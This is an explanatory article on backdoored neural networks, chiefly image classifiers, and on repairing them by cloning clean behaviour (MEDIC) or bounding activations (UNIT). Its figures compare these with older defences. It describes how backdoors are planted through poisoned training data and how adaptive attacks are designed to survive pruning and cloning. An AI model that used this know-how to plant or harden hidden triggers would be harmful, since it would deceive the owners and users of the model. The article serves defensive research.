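# Removing backdoors from trained models by cloning clean behaviour or bounding activations

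## What a backdoored model is and what its owner can do about it

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects unless the input contains a certain trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of sunglasses on a face or a noise pattern in a voice recording. Research on these attacks dates from 2017 and began mainly with image classifiers, though *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) already lists attacks on text, audio and game-playing systems.

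Repair means changing a model after training, or limiting its internal signals, so that the trigger stops working. The person doing the repair does not know the trigger. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trains a fresh copy of the model that imitates only the computation needed for clean inputs. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) caps each neuron's output. Both methods followed several years of simpler repairs that worked on only some backdoors.

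### A yellow square on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a neural network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied images of stop signs from its training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the original training set and the altered copies. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. The yellow square separates the relabelled stop signs from the correctly labelled ones, so the network learns to use it as it would any other visual cue.

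The resulting model classified 89.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs that had the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images do not contain the yellow square. A buyer who checks the model on held-out photographs sees an accuracy 0.7 points below the clean model's, which is too small a gap to raise suspicion. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, one backdoored model made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the clean model did. More testing of the same kind would not help, because the buyer would have to guess the trigger.

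The attacker does not have to be the buyer's contractor. Gao and colleagues note that backdoors can also come from pretrained models in public collections and training data from untrusted sources. They also distinguish backdoors from two related attacks. An adversarial example is a change to an input, usually computed for that one input, that fools a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger is a pattern the attacker chooses freely and can reuse on any input. Conventional data poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, so a normal test would reveal it.

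To see what a repair can get hold of, one has to look inside the network. A network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each compute one number from the numbers in the layer before. That number is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer $i$ the rule is

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the previous layer's activations, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and offsets that training sets, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The common choice for $\phi$, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a neuron is either silent or active to some degree. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model (convolutional layers are the ones that pick out visual features) Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the yellow square was in the picture. Most early repairs rest on that observation.

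Not every trigger is a yellow square. Tests of repairs use these kinds:

- Patch: a small fixed shape on the image, like the yellow square.
- Blended image: a second picture or a noise pattern mixed into the whole image.
- Warp: a slight bending of the picture.
- Filter: a change of colour and tone over the whole image, of the sort Instagram offers.
- Input-specific: a pattern that differs from one image to the next.
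- Clean-label: a trigger that the attacker adds only to training images already in the target class (the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive), so that every label stays correct.

How much a defence's good result shows depends on which attacks it was tested against. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple visible patches and few included clean-label attacks.

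### What the owner has to work with

The owner of a suspect model has its weights and a small clean sample, a set of trusted examples without the trigger. The owner does not have the trigger, a trusted copy of the model or the full training set, and often cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues give the owner 5% of the clean training data. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, mostly use 1%, or 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small images in ten classes. The attacker, by contrast, may have controlled the entire training process.

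These assumptions have lasted. Abad and colleagues call the clean sample a standard assumption, and nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed start from a finished model. *BAPLe++* (November 2026) describes much the same situation for medical models, in which an attacker poisons a small fraction of the data and the user validates only on clean data. In this case the backdoor is in a learned prompt, a small add-on that adapts a frozen model to a task, and the attacker can spread it through public repositories.

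Discarding a backdoored model may not be practical. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, notes that an owner with an uncommon task may find no other supplier, and that an owner who has only the model and some validation data cannot retrain it.

The clean sample is too small to train a replacement. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10. With 2,500 clean images, a network trained from random weights reached 50% accuracy, while the backdoored network reached 84% after further training on the same images. With 500 images, the figures were 31% and 78%. The new network had effectively no backdoor (only 0.4% of triggered images got the attacker's label in the 2,500-image case), but it was too inaccurate to replace the original, which was right about 85% of the time. A useful repair therefore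 has to preserve what the suspect model has learned, because the owner cannot rebuild it from the sample.

Xu and colleagues turn this into two conditions. Write $f^*$ for the backdoored model and $f^c$ for the repaired one. On clean inputs the two should give nearly the same output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|f^c(x) - f^*(x)\|^2 \approx 0.$$

On a triggered input $x$ for which the attacker wants the label $y$, the repaired model should nearly always answer something else:

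$$\Pr\,[\,f^c(x) \neq y\,] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with $\delta$ a small number. The second condition does not ask for the right answer, and that has consequences for how to read almost every result in this field.

### A low attack success rate is not a correct answer

Researchers mostly report clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's output. Wu and Wang exclude images that already belong to the target class when they compute ASR. Otherwise, a perfect model would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equal classes, because it would label the target-class images correctly.

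A third measure, accuracy on triggered inputs, is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives their true label. The following made-up example shows why it matters, using two repairs and 100 stop signs with the yellow square.

| The model's answer | Before repair | After repair A | After repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (attacker's choice) | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop (correct) | 7 | 90 | 15 |
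| Warning | 3 | 5 | 80 |
| ASR | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy on triggered inputs | 7% | 90% | 15% |

Both repairs reduce ASR from 90% to 5%, so both satisfy the second condition above if $\delta$ is 0.05. But after repair B the model misreads 85 of the 100 stop signs. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal these errors either, because no clean image carries the square. Repair B helps somewhat, since the attacker can no longer choose the model's answer, but the attacker can still make the model misread the sign.

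*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses a stricter measure for a traffic-sign attack meant to cause any wrong answer. It defines attack success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. If clean accuracy is 90%, repair A scores 0% on this measure and repair B scores 83%. The main comparisons in *MEDIC* and *UNIT* give only ASR and clean accuracy.

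### The older repairs

Papers on newer methods repeatedly use six repairs as baselines, along with neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. *BadBone* (2026) still tests its attack against Neural Cleanse and neural attention distillation.

Fine-tuning continues the training of the suspect model on the clean sample. Liu and colleagues explain that this can leave the backdoor in place, because training only updates neurons that are active on at least one training input. A neuron that responds only to the trigger therefore keeps its weights. Larger training steps can weaken the backdoor further, but they also reduce clean accuracy. When Wu and Wang doubled the step size, ASR for a blended trigger fell from 47% to 10%, but the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks rose from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

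In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. On the traffic-sign network, Liu and colleagues found that, by the stricter measure, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 92%, while Fine-Pruning reduced it to 29%.

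Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes, rather than inactive ones. Wu and Wang noticed that slightly rescaling a backdoored network's weights, in the direction that did the most damage, made it classify clean images as the target class. ANP therefore learns a score between 0 and 1 for each neuron, choosing the scores to keep the network accurate under this rescaling, and deletes the neurons with low scores.

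Neural Cleanse tries to recover the trigger. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. They treat a class with an abnormally small pattern as the attacker's target. The defender can then prune the neurons that respond to the pattern, or fine-tune the model on correctly labelled images that contain it.

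*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2022) introduced I-BAU. The method looks for a change to the inputs in the clean sample that makes the model fail, and adjusts the weights so that the change stops working. Its contribution is to account for how the best change and the best weights depend on each other.

SEAM, short for selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then trains the model on the correct labels to restore the proper task. The backdoor is meant to stay forgotten because the clean images do not contain its trigger.

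Cheng and colleagues ran all six against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data as the clean sample.

| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR on its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.6% | 28.4% | 74.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 89.7% | 20.2% | 84.5% |
| ANP | 91.0% | 27.3% | 93.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.4% | 18.8% | 97.9% |
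| I-BAU | 90.0% | 24.4% | 87.9% |
| SEAM | 91.5% | 8.1% | 24.2% |

As the last column shows, Neural Cleanse brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 2% on eight of the 14 attacks but barely reduced it on two others, whose triggers are a wave-like pattern and a reflection of another image. This is consistent with its method, which looks for an unusually small trigger, because these two triggers spread over the whole picture. An owner who does not know the trigger cannot tell which result to expect.

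These numbers come from the developers of a competing method, and they depend heavily on the set-up. For ANP against the wave-like trigger, Wu and Wang report a remaining ASR of 0.3% with 500 clean images. Cheng and colleagues report 37% with about five times as many, on the same benchmark and type of network, and Xu and colleagues report 74% on a different network. How the attacker trains may partly explain these differences. Xu and colleagues found that backdoors became much harder to remove when the attacker used data augmentation, the routine practice of training on randomly altered versions of each image. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and also saw effectiveness vary substantially between set-ups.

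### Neurons that do two jobs

Pruning is harder when a backdoor shares neurons with clean behaviour. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, that confined clean and triggered activity to the same small set of neurons. In a speech recogniser with an ordinary backdoor, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 13% and clean accuracy by 4%. Achieving the same protection against the adaptive attack reduced clean accuracy by 55%. In a face recogniser, the adaptive backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

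Fine-tuning is more likely to work here because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so training can change them. It completely removed the adaptive backdoor from the face recogniser, but only reduced the attack success rate in the speech recogniser from 78% to 52%. Fine-Pruning reduced the rate to zero in both models, so a backdoor that shares neurons with clean behaviour can still be removed.

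Later attacks have been harder to remove. Cheng and colleagues tested one that blends a pattern into the image and poisons the data to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. Its ASR was 83% before repair and between 18% and 70% after each of the six older methods. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to "hybrid neurons", which respond to both normal features and the trigger. Deleting such a neuron damages the classifier, but keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images has a similar problem, because the clean task depends on the neuron and so creates little pressure to change it. This is more a proposed explanation than a measured result, though Xu and colleagues give the same reason for the accuracy lost in pruning.

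A neuron that serves both clean inputs and the backdoor can still activate more strongly for one than for the other. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron is active as well as on which neurons are active. Pruning cannot use that difference because it keeps or deletes the whole neuron.

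## How a clean copy is trained from a backdoored model

In MEDIC, the defender starts with a new network, the clone, whose random weights contain no backdoor, and trains it to reproduce the old network's internal activations on the clean sample. This avoids having to choose between keeping and deleting a neuron that serves both clean inputs and the backdoor. Suppose a neuron in the old network responds both to stop signs and to the yellow square. Its counterpart in the clone is trained only on the response to stop signs, because no training image contains the square.

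Xu and colleagues expect a clone that matches every activation to keep the backdoor, because such matching tends to lead it back to the backdoored model's weights. MEDIC therefore gives each neuron an importance weight for each image. The clone has to match the important neurons closely and can differ on the rest.

### From random weights to a finished clone

The clone has the same architecture as the backdoored network, so each neuron has exactly one counterpart. Ordinary distillation often trains a student with a different architecture and matches mainly the outputs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, and Xu and colleagues count each position as a separate neuron. Each image therefore provides thousands of values for the clone to match, instead of the single label used in ordinary training.

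Activations come on very different scales. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 50 and another from 0 to 0.5, the first will drown out the second in a plain squared difference. The defender therefore estimates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each neuron's activation over the clean sample. Networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations, already store such figures. The cloning loss then measures each mismatch in standard deviations:

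$$L_{\text{clone}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f^*_i(x)-f^c_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $f^*_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the backdoored network on image $x$, $f^c_i(x)$ is the activation of its counterpart in the clone, and $w_i(x)$ is the importance weight.

The weight combines two criteria, and MEDIC computes both from the backdoored network. The activation criterion favours neurons whose activation on this image is far from their average:

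$$w^{\text{act}}(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\tau\,\frac{|f^*(x)-\mu|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers $z_i$ into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest number getting the largest share. The share for $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The impact criterion favours neurons with a strong effect on the classification. It uses the gradient of the classification loss $\ell$, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's activation changes. Multiplying by $\sigma_i$ makes neurons on different scales comparable:

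$$g_i(x) = \sigma_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f^*_i(x)}, \qquad w^{\text{imp}}(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\tau\,|g(x)|\right).$$

(The formula in the paper has no absolute-value bars around the gradient, but the text beside it calls for the gradient's magnitude.) The importance weight is the geometric mean of the two shares, so it is high only if both are reasonably high:

$$w_i(x) = \sqrt{w^{\text{act}}_i(x)\cdot w^{\text{imp}}_i(x)}.$$

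The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. MEDIC multiplies by it in the softmax, whereas most of machine learning divides by it, so a higher $\tau$ concentrates the weight on a few neurons instead of evening it out. At $\tau = 0$ all neurons count equally.

The clone also learns from the true labels of the clean images, through the usual classification loss. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{clone}}, \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

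For each batch of clean images, the defender runs both networks, computes the importance weights and the two losses, and updates only the clone. The example command that Xu and colleagues published with their code uses $\tau = 5$ and runs for 60 epochs (passes through the clean sample), twice as many as their fine-tuning baseline needs. Cleaning a model usually takes about 15 minutes.

### The weights for three neurons

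In this example, a backdoored traffic-sign network receives a clean photograph of a stop sign. Of three neurons in the network, one responds to the sign's red border, one to blue sky and one to the attacker's yellow square. The numbers below are invented.

| | Red border | Blue sky | Yellow square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on this image | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean over the clean sample | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
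| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Importance weight at $\tau=0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Importance weight at $\tau=1$ | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Importance weight at $\tau=5$ | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.0055 |

For the red-border neuron at $\tau = 1$, the activation share is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{1.5}+e^{0.2}) = 0.56$ and the impact share is $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+e^{0.2}+e^{0.8}) = 0.44$. The weight is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44} \approx 0.50$.

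The yellow-square neuron scores high on impact because the classification would change a lot if the neuron became active. But its activation on this photograph is close to its usual level, so the activation criterion lowers its weight. The blue-sky neuron is clearly active but hardly affects the classification. At $\tau = 5$, a mismatch of one standard deviation adds about 150 times as much to the clone's loss in the red-border neuron as in the yellow-square neuron. The clone's yellow-square neuron can therefore differ from the original's with almost no penalty, at least on this image.

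The importance weights differ from image to image. If a photograph shows a yellow warning sign, the same neuron may be both active and useful, and then the clone has to copy it. Pruning removes or keeps a neuron for all inputs, whereas MEDIC weights it separately for each image. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a right-turn sign that a network misclassified as a stop sign when a yellow polygon was added. They compared the network's activations with and without the polygon to find the neurons that carried the backdoor. Those neurons had low importance weights on the clean picture.

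### Nine attacks and five older repairs

Xu and colleagues tested MEDIC on nine attacks. Seven were on CIFAR-10, where the clean sample was 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. The other two, Polygon and Filter, came from a public backdoor benchmark and used street scenes from the KITTI collections. For these, the clean sample was 0.5%.

The comparison included fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, neural attention distillation (NAD), adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and mode connectivity repair (MCR). MCR, from the paper by Zhao and colleagues, blends the weights of the backdoored network with those of a fine-tuned copy. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair, averaged over five runs. The fourth column shows whichever of the five older repairs did best on each attack.

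| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Best older repair | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Label | 100.0% | 89.2% | 69.9% (ANP) | 16.8% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 94.5% | 68.3% | 41.9% (Fine-Pruning) | 1.5% |
| BadNets | 100.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% (ANP) | 3.6% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 7.6% | 4.6% (MCR) | 6.2% |
| Warp | 96.5% | 13.2% | 4.4% (MCR) | 3.7% |
| Polygon | 99.9% | 60.4% | 19.4% (NAD) | 13.2% |
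| Filter | 100.0% | 62.0% | 19.5% (ANP) | 17.8% |
| Adaptive 1 | 79.3% | 37.1% | 9.4% (MCR) | 7.1% |
| Adaptive 2 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 24.4% (ANP) | 4.3% |

On average, MEDIC reduced ASR by 79.5 points, while ANP, the best of the older repairs overall, reduced it by 53.8. MEDIC lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points and ANP lowered it by 4.5. These are the averages printed in the paper, but they match its results only if the Warp attack is excluded. Over all nine attacks, the average ASR reductions are 81.0 points for MEDIC and 58.0 for ANP, a slightly smaller gap.

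The averages combine two quite different cases, and BadNets is the easy one. Fine-tuning leaves an ASR of 3.2% and MEDIC leaves 3.6%, so training a clone has no benefit against this attack. Xu and colleagues likewise say that when a backdoor is fragile, the best repair is the one that changes the model least.

The Clean Label attack is hard to remove. The attacker distorts the chosen training images until a classifier no longer recognises them, then adds the trigger, a small square patch. Fine-tuning still leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.2%, and Fine-Pruning leaves 99.6%. MEDIC leaves a much lower ASR of 16.8%, but that is still high enough for the attack to be usable.

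For most attacks, at least one older repair comes fairly close to MEDIC, but the best one changes from attack to attack, and an owner who doesn't have the trigger cannot tell which to use. The older repairs also vary a lot from run to run. Over the five runs, the standard deviation of ASR was 23.9 points for Fine-Pruning on the wave pattern and 22.0 points for NAD on Adaptive 2, while MEDIC's standard deviation never exceeded 4.6 points. For someone who will run the repair once and cannot check the result, MEDIC's consistency may matter nearly as much as its lower average.

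The clones were also much more accurate than networks trained from random weights in the ordinary way. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the clones reached 80% to 85% accuracy, while a new network that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same number of images reached 50%. The two papers used different networks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

The two adaptive attacks in the table specifically target cloning. In Adaptive 1, the trigger consists of ordinary objects from other classes, so its features also occur in clean images. In Adaptive 2, the attacker optimises the trigger to maximise the cloning loss. MEDIC reduced ASR to 7.1% under Adaptive 1 and 4.3% under Adaptive 2. In another test, the attacker trained the network to keep its activations on triggered images close to those on clean images. MEDIC reduced ASR from 97.3% to 2.7% in this test, while the best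 older repair method left it at 68.9%. The same group designed the defence and chose the adaptive attacks, so a determined outsider might well find a stronger attack.

### What each part contributes

MEDIC differs from fine-tuning in several ways, including its random start, cloning loss and importance weights. Cloning without importance weights, so that every neuron counts equally, left an average ASR of 36%, compared with 8.5% when they were used. The random start and cloning loss therefore account for much of the backdoor's removal, but on their own they are about as effective as NAD, which left an average ASR of 37% over the nine attacks. MEDIC's advantage over the older repairs depends on the importance weights.

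Raising the temperature from 0 to 5 reduced the attack success rate by up to 70%, depending on the attack, and lowered accuracy by at most 4%.

The activation criterion is more useful than the impact criterion. Xu and colleagues tested each alone and both together on the Clean Label attack, at temperatures from 1 to 7. The impact criterion alone kept accuracy high but never fully removed the backdoor. The activation criterion alone did much better, and combining the two gave the best balance between accuracy and ASR. The activation criterion also mattered more in the three-neuron example, where the yellow-square neuron had a large impact and only its ordinary activation level identified it as a backdoor neuron.

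More clean data helps most where the backdoor is stubborn. Doubling the sample to 10% of the training set had these effects:

| Attack | ASR with 5% | ASR with 10% | Accuracy with 5% | Accuracy with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Label | 16.8% | 6.9% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Wave pattern | 1.5% | 0.5% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| BadNets | 3.6% | 3.2% | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| Adaptive 1 | 7.1% | 5.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
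| Reflection | 6.2% | 4.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% |

An owner who can collect another 2,500 trusted images should probably do so before adjusting anything else.

### When the attacker trains without augmentation

Most of MEDIC's lead depends on how the attacker trained the model. In all the CIFAR-10 results above, the attacker used data augmentation such as random cropping. Xu and colleagues repeated three of the attacks (Clean Label, the wave pattern and BadNets) without it. The table gives the average ASR after repair across these three.

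| Repair | Attacker used augmentation | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 53.6% | 6.1% |
| Fine-Pruning | 48.9% | 6.3% |
| NAD | 51.6% | 5.7% |
| MCR | 49.8% | 3.1% |
| ANP | 48.7% | 6.0% |
| MEDIC | 7.3% | 4.6% |

MEDIC's lead of more than 40 points almost disappeared, and MCR overtook it. On the wave pattern, MEDIC had the highest remaining ASR of the six methods, at 5.1%. The test was slightly unfair to MEDIC, which assumes that the clean images used for repair look like the ones the backdoored network learned from. They no longer did, because the defender still used augmentation during repair. Even so, the older repair methods left little of the backdoor in place.

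Xu and colleagues argue that an owner should care most about the results for the hard cases, since attackers will prefer backdoors that survive repair. Their figures also support this focus. With augmentation, the backdoored models were between 3 and 7 points more accurate on clean images, so an attacker who wants people to download the model has good reason to use it even without considering repair. The summary on their code page limits its claim of a strong advantage for MEDIC to backdoors that are deep in the model and hard to remove.

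Augmentation cannot be the only explanation, though. Cheng and colleagues also tested the Clean Label attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data, but on a larger network, ResNet-18. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 3.7% and NAD left 4.4%, whereas in the MEDIC comparison the same repairs left 99.6% and 95.9%. The ResNet-18 model was 94.6% accurate before repair, which usually requires augmentation, so its attacker probably used augmentation too.

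Accuracy may explain part of the difference. In the ResNet-18 test, the two repairs lowered clean accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, about twice as much as in the MEDIC comparison. Perhaps they can remove this backdoor if the defender accepts a larger loss. Cheng and colleagues also varied the settings of Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP on this attack and found that small changes had large effects on the results. When a baseline fails completely in one paper and nearly succeeds in another, the difference reflects its settings as much as the method.

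Cheng and colleagues mention cloning as an existing approach but did not run it, so they give no MEDIC result for that ResNet-18 model. The evidence for MEDIC's advantage on hard backdoors therefore comes mainly from its own developers' experiments. The CIFAR-10 models that MEDIC's developers released are small versions of a type of network called Wide ResNet.

### Choosing the temperature without the trigger

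Xu and colleagues adjusted MEDIC's temperature until the clone's test accuracy was close to that of the other repairs. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, because a defender can usually lower the attack success rate further by giving up accuracy, so a comparison at unequal accuracy would mean little. The adjustment also uses no information about the trigger.

An owner can't tell from this where to stop. The owner can measure the clone's accuracy on clean images held back from training, but not its ASR. Accepting a two-point loss in accuracy might be enough to remove one backdoor but leave another mostly intact, and the owner couldn't tell the two clones apart. Even accuracy is hard to measure with so little data. If the owner holds back 500 of the 2,500 images and the clone is right on 85% of them, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is most of the 2.3 points of accuracy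 that MEDIC loses on average.

The temperature of 5 in the published command is a starting point, but the right value depends on the network. Xu and colleagues tried MEDIC against BadNets on three other architectures and could bring ASR below 5% on each. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, accuracy fell faster than on the others as the temperature rose. On the Clean Label attack, a larger $\lambda$ made the clone more accurate but also brought back more of the backdoor, because the clone followed the old network more closely. Raising $\lambda$ and the temperature together increased accuracy and lowered ASR. An owner tuning these values can measure accuracy but not ASR.

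MEDIC is not the only defence whose settings are hard to choose. In their review, Abad and colleagues concluded that researchers had found the settings of most defences by experiment and offered no clear strategy for choosing them in an unknown situation.

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later tested MEDIC outside the conditions it was designed for, by adapting it to encoders. An encoder is a network that learns from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of features, which other people then use to build classifiers. The lack of labels is a problem for MEDIC, because its classification loss and impact criterion both need them. The paper proposes a competing method, though it shares an author with MEDIC.

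With 2,000 clean images, MEDIC reduced the average ASR of the BadEncoder attack from 97.7% to 14.0%, the lowest of the seven existing repairs that Han and colleagues tried. But the classifiers' average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 65.8%, compared with a drop of about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and KITTI. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 17.5% and an accuracy of 68.2%. On a second attack, which poisons the encoder's training images, MEDIC again had the lowest ASR, at 10.6% against 16.9% for fine-tuning, but the classifiers were about 4 points less accurate than after fine-tuning. MEDIC mostly removed the backdoor in both cases, and some of the remaining ASR comes from ordinary errors, since a clean classifier also assigns some triggered images to the target class.

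## Why a copy can keep the skill and lose the backdoor

Xu and colleagues support MEDIC with two theoretical arguments, one for why a clone can learn the clean task from a small sample and one for why it need not learn the backdoor. Together, they imply that the more closely a clone follows the old network, the less data it needs, but the more of the backdoor it may copy.

### Why a small clean sample can be enough

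The argument about sample size concerns the clone's regret, meaning how much higher its average loss on new clean images is than the backdoored network's. The loss $\ell$ runs from 0, when the correct class wins by a clear margin, to 1, when a wrong class wins. For a clean sample of $n$ images, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f^c(x_j),y_j)-\ell(f^*(x_j),y_j)\big]}_{\text{training error}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\hat{R}}_{\text{function complexity}} \;+\; \underbrace{3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

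The training error is the same gap in loss, measured on the clean sample. It is close to zero for any method, because a large network can fit a few thousand images. The uncertainty depends only on $n$ and $\delta$, so it is also the same for every method. With 2,500 images and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.08.

The remaining factor is function complexity, which the Rademacher complexity $\hat{R}$ measures. Suppose we toss a coin for every image in the sample and write down $+1$ or $-1$. $\hat{R}$ measures how well the best function that training could produce can match these signs. If training could produce only one function, $\hat{R}$ is zero. If it could produce functions that match any pattern of signs, $\hat{R}$ is large, and a good result on the sample may be luck.

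Cloning reduces this freedom. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose activations are $g(x)$, and an output layer with weights $H$. The difference between the clone's outputs and the old network's outputs splits into two parts:

$$H^c g^c(x) - H^* g^*(x) = H^c\big(g^c(x)-g^*(x)\big) + (H^c-H^*)\,g^*(x).$$

Ordinary distillation limits only the left-hand side, so large differences in the hidden layer can cancel out on the clean sample and reappear on new images. Cloning also keeps $g^c(x)-g^*(x)$ small. If $A$ is the limit on complexity that comes from matching outputs, and $B$ the limit that comes from the right-hand side, then

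$$\hat{R}_{\text{distillation}} \le A, \qquad \hat{R}_{\text{clone}} \le \min(A, B).$$

A made-up example shows how this can affect the sample size. Suppose the owner accepts a regret of 0.3 and the training error is zero. The bound requires about 1,660 images if the complexity term $2\hat{R}$ is 0.2, and about 415 if it is 0.1.

The theorem only compares upper limits on error, though, so a smaller limit for the clone doesn't prove that it makes fewer mistakes. If $B$ is larger than $A$, the limits are equal. The proof covers a two-layer network, and Xu and colleagues expect it to extend to deeper ones. It also assumes that the clone and the distilled student match the old network's outputs equally well.

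Their measurements are more convincing than the theorem. On a CIFAR-10 model with the Clean Label backdoor, a clone trained with 1,000 images, or 2% of the training data, lost almost no clean accuracy. Distillation and ordinary training from random weights both lost a noticeable amount. Ordinary training needed at least ten times as many images as cloning.

None of this concerns the trigger, because the regret is measured only on clean images. The importance weights may even weaken the argument, since they allow many of the clone's hidden neurons to differ from the original's.

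### A backdoor in two features

Xu and colleagues use a classifier with only two features to explain why the backdoor does not transfer to the copy. For inputs in the positive class, the strong feature $z_1$ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, and the weak feature $z_2$ between 0 and 0.1. For the negative class, both ranges are negated. The classifier outputs "positive" if $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$ is above zero.

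The attacker wants the classifier to label positive inputs as negative. Raising the strong feature would make an input look more positive, so the trigger has to use the weak one. Suppose the weights are $(1, -0.5)$ and the trigger sets $z_2$ to 2. The table compares this classifier with a clone after one training step, explained below.

| Positive-class input | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Score, backdoored (1, −0.5) | Score, clone (0.55, 0.05) |
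|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest clean input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average clean input | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average input with trigger | 0.55 | 2 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| Very clear input with trigger | 0.99 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.64 |

The backdoored classifier gets every clean input right, because even the hardest one scores above zero. It gets every triggered positive input wrong, because $z_1$ never exceeds 1 and the trigger subtracts 1. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are therefore both 100%. The negative weight causes no errors on clean data because the weak feature is too small there to change the answer.

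A clone starts from weights $(0, 0)$ and is trained at first without any cloning term. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,(w_1z_1+w_2z_2))$, where the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each step raises each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times its feature, over the inputs whose loss is not yet zero. At the start these averages are 0.55 for the strong feature and 0.05 for the weak one, so a step of size 1 gives the weights $(0.55, 0.05)$. Both features always have the same sign as $y$, so no later step can lower either weight. The weak weight stays positive, and the trigger now pushes positive inputs towards the correct answer.

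Fine-tuning begins at $(1, -0.5)$ with the same averages, so the strong weight moves eleven times as fast as the weak one. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives $(1.055, -0.495)$. ASR falls to about a third after 40 steps and an eighth after 100, mainly because the strong weight grows, and the weak weight is still negative by then. Clean accuracy is 100% from the start, so it gives the owner no reason to continue.

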